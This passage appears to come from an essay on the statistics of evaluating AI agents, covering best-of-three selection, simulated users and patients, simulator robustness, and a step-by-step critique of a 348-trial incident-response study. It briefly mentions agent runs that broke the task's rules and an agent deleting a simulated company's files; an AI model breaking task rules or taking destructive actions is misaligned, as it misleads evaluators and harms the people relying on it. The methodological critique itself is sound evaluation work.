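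Three attempts can be enough to pick a good program, while ranking the scaffolds on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Ranking takes more runs because it requires estimating the average of everything an agent might produce, and the large spread between runs makes that average uncertain. When picking, the team can measure each finished program precisely, and the spread gives it better programs to choose from.

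Several attempts with a cheaper model can also replace one attempt with a more expensive model. The best of three programs from GLM-5.3 Flash had a median score of 0.7473, almost the same as the 0.7482 from a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, the three attempts cost about $2 and the single attempt about $9, not counting the work of checking for rule-breaking. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka designed this selection analysis after scoring the runs, and all the results come from one task, so other teams would need to measure the benefit on their own work.

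### What remained on the next year's flights

The evaluation flights and the hidden test flights both came from 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore retrained the delivered programs and scored them on one million flights from 2007:

| Result for runs that followed the rules | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Range of the six agents' averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
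| Typical run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

On the 2007 flights, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 scored below the starting program on those flights, while none had on the 2006 flights. The larger model's gain was still 3.8 standard errors from zero, but it had shrunk to 0.44 standard deviations, so detecting it would take about 82 runs per arm instead of 21.

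The ranking of individual programs also changed. Within each agent's runs, the correlation between programs' ranks on the two years was only 0.38. More runs on the 2006 flights would have made the estimate of the 0.0280 gain more precise, but they couldn't have shown how much of it would disappear a year later.

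## Whether simulated results carry over to real users and tasks

You can't detect a simulator's errors by running it repeatedly. If the simulated customers are more patient than real ones, they are more patient in every run, so averaging the runs doesn't remove the error.

### What more runs inside one simulator leave unchanged

The designers of a simulator make many choices that they could reasonably have made differently, such as which model plays the customer and how the instructions describe that customer. Suppose researchers build S versions of a simulator and run an agent n times in each. The agent's true mean score varies between versions with standard deviation σ(simulator), and its runs within a version vary with standard deviation σ(run). The variance of the overall average is then

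σ²(simulator)/S + σ²(run)/(S × n)

This is the formula for tasks and repeated runs, with simulator versions in place of tasks. More runs per version shrink only the second term. With standard deviations of 4 points between versions and 5 points between runs:

| Simulator versions | Runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 25 | 2.1 points |
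| 10 | 10 | 1.4 points |

A paper with one simulator version and 100 runs would report a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5 points, an eighth of the correct figure. With 10,000 runs it would report 0.05. Dividing the same 100 runs equally among ten versions lowers the true standard error to 1.4. The observations are then the ten version averages, as with repeated tasks. With only one version, σ(simulator) can't be estimated.

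A σ(simulator) of 4 points is realistic. *Lost in Simulation* tested one agent, GPT-4o, on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with four models playing the customer, and ran each combination three times. The agent's average success rate was 67.0%, 67.8%, 71.3% or 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer. The standard deviation of these four figures is 4.1 points, or about 3.8 after correcting for run-to-run noise. Four models give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points around the 4.1.

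When researchers compare two agents, the relevant σ(simulator) is the spread of the gap between their scores across versions of the simulator. An easygoing customer who adds ten points to both agents' scores doesn't affect the gap, but one who helps agent A more than agent B changes it, and more runs with that customer won't correct it. Researchers can measure this spread by running both agents in every version and analyzing the gaps as paired data.

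The formula leaves out any error that all the versions share. If ten models all play customers who are easier to serve than real people, averaging over them removes the differences between the models but keeps the shared error. If the average is 10 points too high and its standard error is 1.4, the 95% interval extends about 3 points each way and misses the true value by about 7. Only a comparison with real users or real tasks can reveal such an error.

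### Varying the details of a social simulation

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a seemingly trivial choice can matter. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. The instructions told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximize its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as prose, as a bullet list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

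GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bullet list than when it was prose (p < 0.001). The difference between formats was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Two laboratories using GPT-5.2 with different formats could therefore publish precise but contradictory findings about cooperation, and more runs would only make each laboratory more confident in its own result.

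Other choices mattered less. Changing how the agents saw the game's history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation exchanged posts for 15 rounds. Doubling the number of posts in each agent's feed from 5 to 10 raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8% (p = 0.003), while changing the length of the agents' memory had no significant effect. Starting with a slightly more segregated network raised that share from 46.2% to 54.2%, making like-minded interactions the majority.

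Ye and colleagues interpret the network result differently from the bullet-list result. Real social networks differ in how segregated they are, so a finding that depends on the network holds for some networks and not others. A finding that depends on a bullet list is an artifact of the software, because nothing in human cooperation corresponds to one. They propose an audit in which researchers state their claim, decide in advance which changes it should hold under, and report the changes under which it fails. They expect more thorough checks for a policy recommendation than for an exploratory study.

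They anticipate the objection that such audits take too many resources, and answer that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim. Another answer follows from the variance formula: 100 runs spread over ten versions use about as much computing as 100 runs of one version, so the extra work is in writing the versions. Even a result that holds in every version can be wrong, because the versions may all share the same bias.

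### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* looked for a shared bias by replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with people. In 165 retail and airline tasks, 451 participants played the customer, with three conversations per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations. When 31 models played the customer in the same tasks, most of the general-purpose ones produced a higher success rate than people did, up to 77.8%. The highest of so many rates is probably partly due to luck, but luck doesn't explain why most of them err in the same direction. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced rates below 63.6%, which the paper attributes to difficulty following the role-play instructions.

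Simulated customers may be easier to serve because they write differently from people. In the conversations, 29.0% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow their instructions. In one of its examples, the customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step that the task should test. The most common failure that *UserProxyBench* found barely shows in the agent's score, so a researcher who looks only at scores would miss it.

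In a small trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini received instructions, based on the human conversations, to behave more like a person. The instructions made some of its behavior more lifelike, but the difference between simulated and human success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29 on the paper's calibration measure.

The human participants also rated the outcomes, and their ratings often contradicted τ-bench's automatic score. They rated 70.6% of the trials scored as failures as successful, and 33% of the trials scored as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. A customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, so the ratings aren't always right either. But the agent with the highest automatic score may not be the one customers prefer.

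*Lost in Simulation* found that simulation underestimated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The researchers first ran GPT-4o with a simulated customer five times on each task, then chose 18 retail tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, each attempted four of these tasks with the agent. With American participants, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved in simulation and 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time. The simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 points across the levels. Because the errors partly cancel, the overall averages were much closer, at 50% in simulation and 45.2% with people.

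Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still solve it sometimes. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks with no successes in five runs would average 14% success in new runs with the same simulated customer, and tasks with three successes would average 57%. The results with people also differ from these figures, so selection doesn't explain all of the pattern. New simulated runs would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of replacing the simulated customer with people.

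The agent's success rate also differed by the user's dialect. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. A single simulated success rate can't be accurate for both groups, so a claim about real users needs to specify which users it covers.

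The two studies show that simulated scores can be wrong by 10 points or more. Because neither study had people try a second agent, they can't show how often simulated scores would favor the worse agent.

A language model can also simulate the software that an agent operates, where errors are easier to check. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stored data, a command and the code behind it, and asked them to predict the reply and the updated data. When the command changed nothing, the models got the data right at least 97% of the time. With one or two changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the correct reply 80% of the time but got the data right only 22% of the time. With seven to twelve changes, it got the data right 4% of the time. An agent could therefore often receive a correct confirmation while the record behind it was wrong. Some of the data errors are unavoidable,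 because the test requires an exact match even for details such as clock times that a model may have no way to know. An ordinary program is still a safer choice for keeping the records in a simulated shop, even if a model plays the customers.

### Simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared simulated patients with people in a randomized experiment. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what care to seek, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they liked. Each group gave 600 answers across ten scenarios.

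When the chatbots received the full description and answered on their own, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message left out important information. People also often failed to adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions.

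Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of chatbot and scenario. The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose incorrectly.

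This lack of variation makes the simulated results less precise than they look. Bean and colleagues report the 57.3% with a margin of error of 5.6 points, which would be right for 300 independent conversations. But the ten conversations in each combination nearly always had the same result, so the margin for new scenarios should be about three times as wide.

The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Across the ten scenarios, when simulated patients' accuracy on the level of care was 10 points higher, real people's accuracy was on average only 2.0 to 3.3 points higher, depending on the chatbot. Accuracy in naming conditions showed no relationship between the two groups. The slopes for the level of care would be shallow even if the simulated patients ranked the scenarios perfectly, because simulated scores were mostly 0% or 100% and human scores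 varied less. All the slopes are also imprecise because each chatbot had only ten scenarios. Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, and newer chatbots may ask better questions, but the results are a clear reason not to rely on simulated patients alone when deciding whether a medical chatbot is ready for the public.

### Realistic answers and accurate differences

A simulator used to compare two arms has to get the difference between them right. Researchers often check whether a simulator's answers resemble people's, but that isn't enough for a comparison. If simulated scores are 3 points too high in one arm and 3 points too low in the other, each arm looks realistic, but the difference is off by 6 points.

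Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how closely the two kinds of accuracy are linked. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. They gave three small models each participant's profile and any climate message the participant had received, and asked for that participant's answers. They compared the models with two standard regression methods trained on the human data.

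The models' answers differed from the real ones by an average of 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, close to the regressions' 23.0 and 23.7. The treatment effect is the difference between the average answers with and without a message. The models' estimates of it were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, the rank correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the effects was 0.10.

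That correlation is probably somewhat too low, because the experiment averaged about 80 people per message in each country. The measured effects are therefore uncertain by several points, and this noise pulls the correlation toward zero. The noise doesn't explain why the models' error was twice that of the regressions, since both were compared with the same measured effects.

Li and Ji found that choosing the prompt that produces the most realistic answers can make a simulator's effect estimates worse. They compared prompts using only people who had received no message, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the responses of six similar participants, but that prompt made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of how much people would do in a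 tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the model to reason about the person's values before answering improved the effect estimates in 8 of 9 combinations, but selecting for realism would not consistently have picked it.

Two further climate experiments with 20,785 participants gave similar results. All three experiments concern climate attitudes. Li and Ji also used small models that are no longer current, so larger models may estimate effects better. Showing this would require comparing the larger models' estimates with measured effects, because realistic answers are only weak evidence of accurate estimates.

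*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) repeated 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics with ten language models as participants. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human effect sizes, the best setup scored 0.265. Because the original results contain some noise, even a perfect imitation of people would score only about 0.93. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes never exceeded 0.31, so the simulations were a poor guide even to which effects are larger. Changing the models' temperature made no consistent difference.

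### A simulator that seems to predict real results

The evidence is more favorable for *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well a model can plan a large job by dividing it among several agents and deciding what information they pass to each other. A program with fixed rules scores each plan without any agent carrying it out, by calculating how much information would survive, how long the work would take and how many tokens it would use. Ren, He and colleagues compared the scores of six planning models with the quality of the work when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, actually did the tasks. The correlation was 0.82 (p = 0.047), and the simulation used 1.3% of the tokens that the real runs used.

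This correlation has only six observations, no matter how many plans each model wrote. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.98, so the simulator could be nearly perfect or nearly useless. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, which is not significant (p = 0.10).

Ren and colleagues also recalculated the correlation six times, leaving out a different model each time:

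| Model left out | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Without Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini, the simulated scores explain 18% of the variance in real quality instead of 67%. All six correlations are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they share most of their data, so they aren't six independent confirmations. If the correlation stayed at 0.82, it would take about 14 models to rule out a value below 0.5.

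Ren and colleagues also found positive correlations with three other agent programs. They acknowledge that the simulator can't reliably predict the time or tokens used in real runs, although these two measures make up two thirds of its score. They advise using OrchBench for a first selection and then testing the best candidates in the real system, which is about as much as results from six models can support.

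### A 47-point lead on simulated medical cases

A very large gap in a simulation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but whether it would hold in practice can still be very uncertain. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

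Park Jeong-min (2026) writes in *Better than Doctors*, a Korean news report, that the set of hard cases had 304 patients. With that many cases, the standard error of the system's 83% is about 2 points, so noise between cases can't account for its 47-point lead.

The size of the lead depends heavily on what resources the doctors have. Park reports that physicians without reference materials got 22% right, so textbooks and internet searches alone added 14 points. In an earlier version of the test, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 generalists scored 19.9% without references, colleagues or specialists. A hospital would normally refer cases this difficult to specialists or a team, and the study doesn't show how well those doctors would have scored.

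The choice of cases also matters. The journal's cases are unusual illnesses with a known answer, while most emergency patients don't have a rare disease. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a particular disease, and a system always recognizes it but also wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others. The system would raise about 20 false alarms for every real case, and a test of only difficult illnesses wouldn't reveal this.

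EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. Showing that the system improves care would require a trial that takes ordinary patients as they arrive, compares doctors who use the system with doctors who work as usual, and measures missed and delayed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and harm. If the trial assigned the system to some doctors and not others, the doctor would be the unit of replication, however many patients each one saw. The results from Bean and colleagues support requiring such a trial, because the chatbots in their study also did well when tested alone but not when people had to use them. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

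### What simulation can do well

In a simulation, unlike in a study of real users, researchers can give two agents exactly the same customers, repeat a failure to find its cause, change one detail at a time, and test dangerous actions safely. If an agent deletes a simulated company's files, no one is harmed, and researchers learn that the agent can do this, even if the company is unrealistic in other ways. A thousand runs without a failure are weaker evidence, because the simulator may lack whatever would trigger one.

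*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, and using simulation alongside data from actual use. Simulation can also help researchers choose which tasks to test for real. Ren and colleagues picked the five tasks on which the models' OrchBench scores differed most. Real results on those tasks ordered 80% of model pairs correctly, compared with 61% for five random tasks.

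A simulator can also rank agents correctly while getting their scores wrong. Suppose agents A and B score 78% and 70% with simulated customers, but 64% and 56% with people. The simulated scores are 14 points too high for both agents, but A is still correctly ranked first. The ranking can be wrong when the simulator removes a difficulty that one agent handles better. For example, if B's main strength is drawing out missing details, a test with simulated customers who volunteer everything won't show it.

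Bean and colleagues' data contain a possible example. Given the full description, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often of the three chatbots (90.8%, against 94.7% for GPT-4o and 99.2% for Llama 3). In conversations with people, it named one most often (73.2%, against 65.7% for GPT-4o and 67.0% for Llama 3), though its lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance (p is about 0.08).

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* suggests comparing many agents with simulated users first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The second step can still require many conversations. If agents succeed about 60% of the time, confirming a lead of 20 percentage points with 80% power takes about 95 independent conversations per agent. Confirming a lead of 8 points takes about 590 per agent, more than the paper collected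 in total. Having people try both agents on the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct the simulated average, for example with prediction-powered inference, which Li and Ji mention. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. Real people then try 100 of those tasks, and the agent succeeds 12 points less often with them than it did with simulated customers on the same 100 tasks. The corrected estimate is 63%. The human results alone would give a standard error of 4.8 points. If simulated and human outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.7, the correction lowers this to just under 4 points. If the correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to nearly 6, and the researchers would do better to analyze only the 100 human conversations.

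## A published comparison of 348 simulated trials, checked step by step

Drammeh's incident-response study is a good one to check because the paper includes the prompts, the scoring rule and the summary statistics. It compares three ways of working out why a server has failed. In the single-prompt arm, TinyLlama, a very small language model, receives one prompt for a diagnosis, a repair plan and a risk assessment. In the "multi-agent" arm, the same model receives three prompts in sequence: one for a diagnosis, one for repair steps based on that diagnosis, and one for an assessment of the risks of those steps. Ordinary code then combines the replies. The third arm is a simulated engineer, whose times are drawn at random.

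The 348 trials are divided equally among three arms, and 116 of the trials involve neither a model nor a person. All of them concern the same incident, in which a login service has an error rate of 45% after an update to version 2.4.0. The reference solution is to return to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections.

The average quality score was 0.692 for the multi-agent system, 0.403 for the single prompt and 0 for the engineer. The multi-agent score had a standard deviation of 0.000, and Drammeh concludes that the system is ready for production because its quality is "deterministic". The abstract of the January 2026 revision repeats this argument. In *AI Agents for Incident Management*, a guide on a software vendor's website, Shah (2026) cites it in advising companies how to build such systems.

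### What the quality score rewards

The score, called Decision Quality, combines three parts:

DQ = 0.40 × validity + 0.30 × specificity + 0.30 × correctness

Validity is the share of recommended actions that are technically possible. Specificity is 1 for an action with a version number or a command such as kubectl (a tool for managing servers), 0.67 for one that only names a service, 0.33 for a generic category and 0 for vague advice such as "check logs". Correctness depends on how many of the nine words in the reference solution also appear in the action. It is 0.25 for an overlap of 10–29%, 0.50 for 30–49% and 1 for at least 70%. The program averages specificity and correctness over all the actions in a run.

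Every action in the study counted as valid, so even a useless answer scored 0.400. The single prompt's average of 0.403 is therefore almost the lowest possible score. The multi-agent system's 0.692 is about halfway between that minimum and the maximum of 1.

Drammeh calls a recommendation actionable if it scores above 0.5. Under the published rule, the answer "restart auth-service" would score 0.676, although restarting is not the solution. The answer "Do not rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" contains a version number and four of the nine reference words, so it would score 0.85, higher than any multi-agent run.

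Only 2 of 115 single-prompt runs scored above 0.5. The published mean and standard deviation fit 113 runs at exactly 0.400, the lowest possible score, and two at about 0.575, though a few other runs may have scored slightly above 0.400. The two high runs account for nearly all of the variation. Drammeh describes the single prompt's quality as unreliable because its standard deviation is 5.7% of its mean. Without those two runs, the single prompt would also have looked deterministic, with a score of 0.400.

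The headline improvements of 80 times in specificity (0.557 / 0.007) and 140 times in correctness (0.417 / 0.003) depend on the same few runs. Two more single-prompt runs like the best two would have roughly halved both ratios.

### Recalculating the test statistics

The t statistic for the two language-model arms is easy to reproduce. The difference in means is 0.692 − 0.403 = 0.289. The multi-agent scores have no spread, so the standard error comes entirely from the single-prompt arm and is 0.023/√115 = 0.00214. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a t of about 135. The published value of 137.2 is within the range that rounding in the means and the standard deviation allows, about 131 to 139.

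The other statistics are harder to reconcile with the published means and standard deviations:

| Statistic (signs omitted) | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| t, single prompt and multi-agent | 137.2 | about 135 |
| Degrees of freedom for that t | 230 | 114 with Welch's test |
| d, single prompt and multi-agent | 18.2 | about 17.8 |
| t, manual and multi-agent | 320.8 | undefined, or above 10,000 |
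| d, manual and multi-agent | 42.6 | undefined, or above 1,300 |
| F for all three arms | 18,472 | about 79,000 |

Student's test has 230 degrees of freedom for two arms of 116 runs. Welch's test has about 114 here because only one arm has any variance. The gap makes no practical difference at a t of 135. Drammeh states that the results leave out one single-prompt run, which would lower Student's figure to 229, but the published 230 and the 345 degrees of freedom for F are based on the full set of 348 trials.

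The d of 42.6 is a more serious problem. It compares the manual arm with the multi-agent arm, and both have a standard deviation of 0.000. If those zeros are exact, the formula divides by zero, so t and d are undefined. If they are rounded, each standard deviation is below 0.0005, so d is at least 0.692/0.0005, which is more than 1,300.

Pooling a standard deviation of 0.023 with one of zero gives 0.023/√2 = 0.01626, and 0.692/0.01626 is 42.6, which matches the published value. The published calculation therefore appears to have used the spread of the single-prompt arm, which isn't part of this comparison. The published t of 320.8 also fits this explanation.

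The F value doesn't match the table either. An F of 18,472 would require the single prompt's standard deviation to be about 0.048, twice the published figure. These errors show that the published test results didn't all come from the data summarized in the table. They don't change which language-model arm scored higher, and correcting F would make the result look stronger.

### One incident and an invented engineer

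All 232 runs of the language model involved the same failed login service, so they provide no information about other incidents. Suppose the multi-agent system were better on 60% of incidents and worse on 40%. A study of one randomly chosen incident would then have a 40% chance of picking the wrong system, and with 116 runs per arm its p-value could still be close to zero.

The manual arm adds no evidence about engineers. It scored 0 for quality because Drammeh gave it no recommended actions to score. An engineer who wrote only "check logs" would have received 0.400. The two quality comparisons with the manual arm therefore test a score fixed in advance.

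The manual times are invented, and they also end at a different point from the measured ones. The language model's time ends when the software returns a summary and a list of actions, while the engineer's is supposed to end when they understand the incident well enough to respond. The model's time therefore leaves out how long someone would need to read its answer and decide whether to trust it.

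In the two language-model arms, the measured times averaged 41.61 seconds for the single prompt and 40.31 for the multi-agent system. Welch's test gives p of about 0.57, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from the single prompt being 3.2 seconds faster to the multi-agent system being 5.8 seconds faster. This supports Drammeh's conclusion that speed doesn't distinguish the two. Drammeh also writes under the main table that all pairwise comparisons were significant, but that can't include the times.

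### Why the score never changed

TinyLlama ran at a temperature of 0.7, which normally makes its wording vary. Yet the multi-agent system scored 0.692 on 116 runs in a row. If each run had a 95% chance of that score, a streak that long would occur about 0.3% of the time. Even at 99%, it would occur only 31% of the time.

The coarse scoring rule could explain part of this, because many different sentences earn the same points. The constant specificity of 0.557 fits three actions that score 1, 0.67 and 0. The paper's example has this pattern, with a rollback command, a database check and advice to monitor error rates. But all three replies would have had to stay within the same scoring steps every time. The example scores 0.667 by the published rule. One more word shared with the reference solution in the third action would raise that to 0.692, so the paper may paraphrase the actions, or the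 scoring program may differ from its description.

A second possibility is that many runs produced the same text. Drammeh set a random seed of 42 in the program that ran the trials. If that program passed the seed to the model for every run, the outputs could be identical. A post on Zenn, a site for programmers, describes using a fixed seed with temperature 0 to get repeatable output from Ollama, the software that served TinyLlama here. But the seed may not have reached the model. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes systems that drop the seed without an error message, so the logs record a seed that had no effect. A shared seed also doesn't readily explain why a few single-prompt runs scored differently from the rest.

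The score could also be constant because ordinary code supplied some of the scored text, such as a default list of actions when the program couldn't read the model's reply. This is speculation, but the single-prompt results make it worth checking. Naming the login service in an action is enough to earn a specificity of 0.67, and the prompt contains that name. Surprisingly, in about 113 of 115 runs, no recommended action named that service or any other.

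The timing is also odd. Three calls in sequence took no longer than one call to the same model, though shorter replies could explain this. Even without the slowest run, the runs would have taken about 2.6 hours one after another, but the paper gives an expected running time of 25 to 30 minutes. If runs overlapped, they shared a server, and the measured times would include waiting for other runs to finish.

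The summary statistics can't distinguish between these explanations, but the raw outputs could. Drammeh states that the code and trial data are public. If the 116 final answers are identical, the next step is to compare the model replies that the code combined into each answer. Identical replies would suggest a shared seed or a cache, in which case the arm contains one observation rather than 116. If the replies vary, the code produced the consistency. If the final answers differ but earn the same points, the scoring rule doesn't capture the variation.

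### Different prompts, different information

The published prompts also give the two systems different information. The third multi-agent prompt gives the previous stable version as v2.3.0, the version in the reference solution, while the single prompt includes only v2.4.0. Drammeh writes that all trials used the same context, and the description of the incident includes the earlier version, so the published prompts may be abridged. If they are complete, the multi-agent system received part of the answer, which the other system had to guess.

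The version number may not have affected the score much. In the paper's example, the rollback action contains kubectl, which earns full specificity by itself. If the action ended with "to the previous version" instead of "to v2.3.0", its correctness would also stay at 0.50.

A difference in the instructions may matter more. The second multi-agent prompt requests specific commands "(e.g., kubectl, systemctl)", version numbers and configuration parameters, while the single prompt requests "specific commands" without examples. The scoring program searches for kubectl, systemctl and version numbers, so the multi-agent prompt described what would earn points. A single prompt could have included the same sentence.

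A p-value can't show whether the gap came from splitting the work, the extra information or the examples of commands, because it is calculated only from the scores, which would be the same in each case. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time, starting with a single prompt that contains everything in the other three prompts.

### The run that took 67 minutes

One single-prompt run took 4,009 seconds, and Drammeh suspects that the model got stuck. Including it raises the single-prompt average from 41.6 to 75.8 seconds and the standard deviation from 17.3 to 368.8 seconds. Even then, the difference from the multi-agent system is not significant (p is about 0.30), because that run also greatly increases the standard error.

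Drammeh leaves the run out of the main results but reports its effect, so readers can judge the exclusion. Whether to include it depends on the question. The typical response time is about 42 seconds with or without it, but a 67-minute delay would matter a great deal to someone waiting for help during a server failure.

The paper then uses the same run as evidence that the multi-agent design is more fault-tolerant, since none of that design's 116 runs got stuck. One failure against none is almost no evidence of a difference. If both systems were equally likely to fail, a single failure would occur in the single-prompt arm half the time. If the multi-agent system's true failure rate were 1 in 116, it would still complete 116 runs without a failure 37% of the time. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1% with 80% power takes roughly 1,100 runs per arm.

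The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Drammeh writes that the system isolates failures and continues with partial results. But the second and third prompts each depend on the reply to the previous one, so a call that never finishes would stop the whole chain unless the code has a time limit. A time limit and a retry would protect a single prompt too.

### What the data support

The difference between the two language-model arms is too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. All 116 multi-agent runs scored above 0.5 (Wilson interval 96.8% to 100%), compared with 2 of 115 single-prompt runs (0.5% to 6.1%). If the published scores are correct, something about the multi-agent setup reliably earned more points on this incident.

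Drammeh discloses that the manual times are simulated, that all the "agents" are calls to one small model, and that the scoring program checks the form of an answer but not its meaning. Drammeh plans to test several incidents and collect ratings from human experts in a second phase. The conclusions go further than these disclosures allow, because testing a system on one incident can't show that its quality will be consistent across a company's incidents.

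The estimated benefit of $70,000 a year for a team with 100 incidents a month assumes that the system saves five minutes of work per incident and reduces downtime by 10%, neither of which Drammeh measured. The paper also gives the downtime saving as $50,000, but reducing a cost of $500 per incident by 10% saves $60,000 over 1,200 incidents.

The evidence supports this headline: "On one simulated login failure, a small language model scored higher on an automated measure of specific wording when it received three prompts instead of one. The three prompts also contained more information and clearer instructions, so the cause of the higher score is unknown."

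### A better experiment with the same number of model calls

The study made about 464 calls to the model, one for each of 116 single-prompt runs and three for each of 116 multi-agent runs. The same number would be enough to test three systems once each on 66 different incidents:

- A single prompt with all the information and instructions (one call).
- The same prompt, followed by two requests to check and improve the answer (three calls).
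- Separate prompts for diagnosis, repair and risk, with the same information and instructions (three calls).

That is seven calls per incident, or 462 in total. The comparison includes the second system because any benefit from three specialized prompts might come simply from giving the model three chances to work on the problem.

Suitable incidents exist. *From Chaos to Confidence* (Arora and Bhavya, 2025) describes more than 50 failure scenarios that IBM Research built in isolated server environments, and *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) refers to a collection of 335 real failures from three companies' systems. But using more incidents doesn't by itself make a comparison fair. Martini (2026) tested a multi-agent system on 17 faults and reports that it located 82% of them, compared with 61.5% for an existing system. The new system used GPT-5-mini and the existing one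 used GPT-4, so the difference in models may account for some or all of the gain.

Researchers can carry out the recommended repair in an isolated server environment and check whether the service recovers, which is better evidence than shared words. They should choose the main comparison and a time limit before starting, and count a stuck run as a failure. They should also use a different seed for each run, confirm that the model receives it, and save every reply. A short pilot would show whether TinyLlama can repair anything at all. If it can't, all three systems will score zero and the researchers will need a stronger model.

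The analysis would treat each incident as one observation and compare the systems' results on the same incidents. If two systems each fixed about half of them, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 percentage points. The experiment would then have 80% power to detect a gain of about 17 points. It could not reliably detect small improvements, but it would be more than precise enough to check a claimed jump from 1.7% to 100%. Preparing 66 incidents would take much more work than repeating one, and so would recruiting and timing engineers for a real manual baseline. Without that baseline, the researchers could still compare the three systems and leave out the claim about people.
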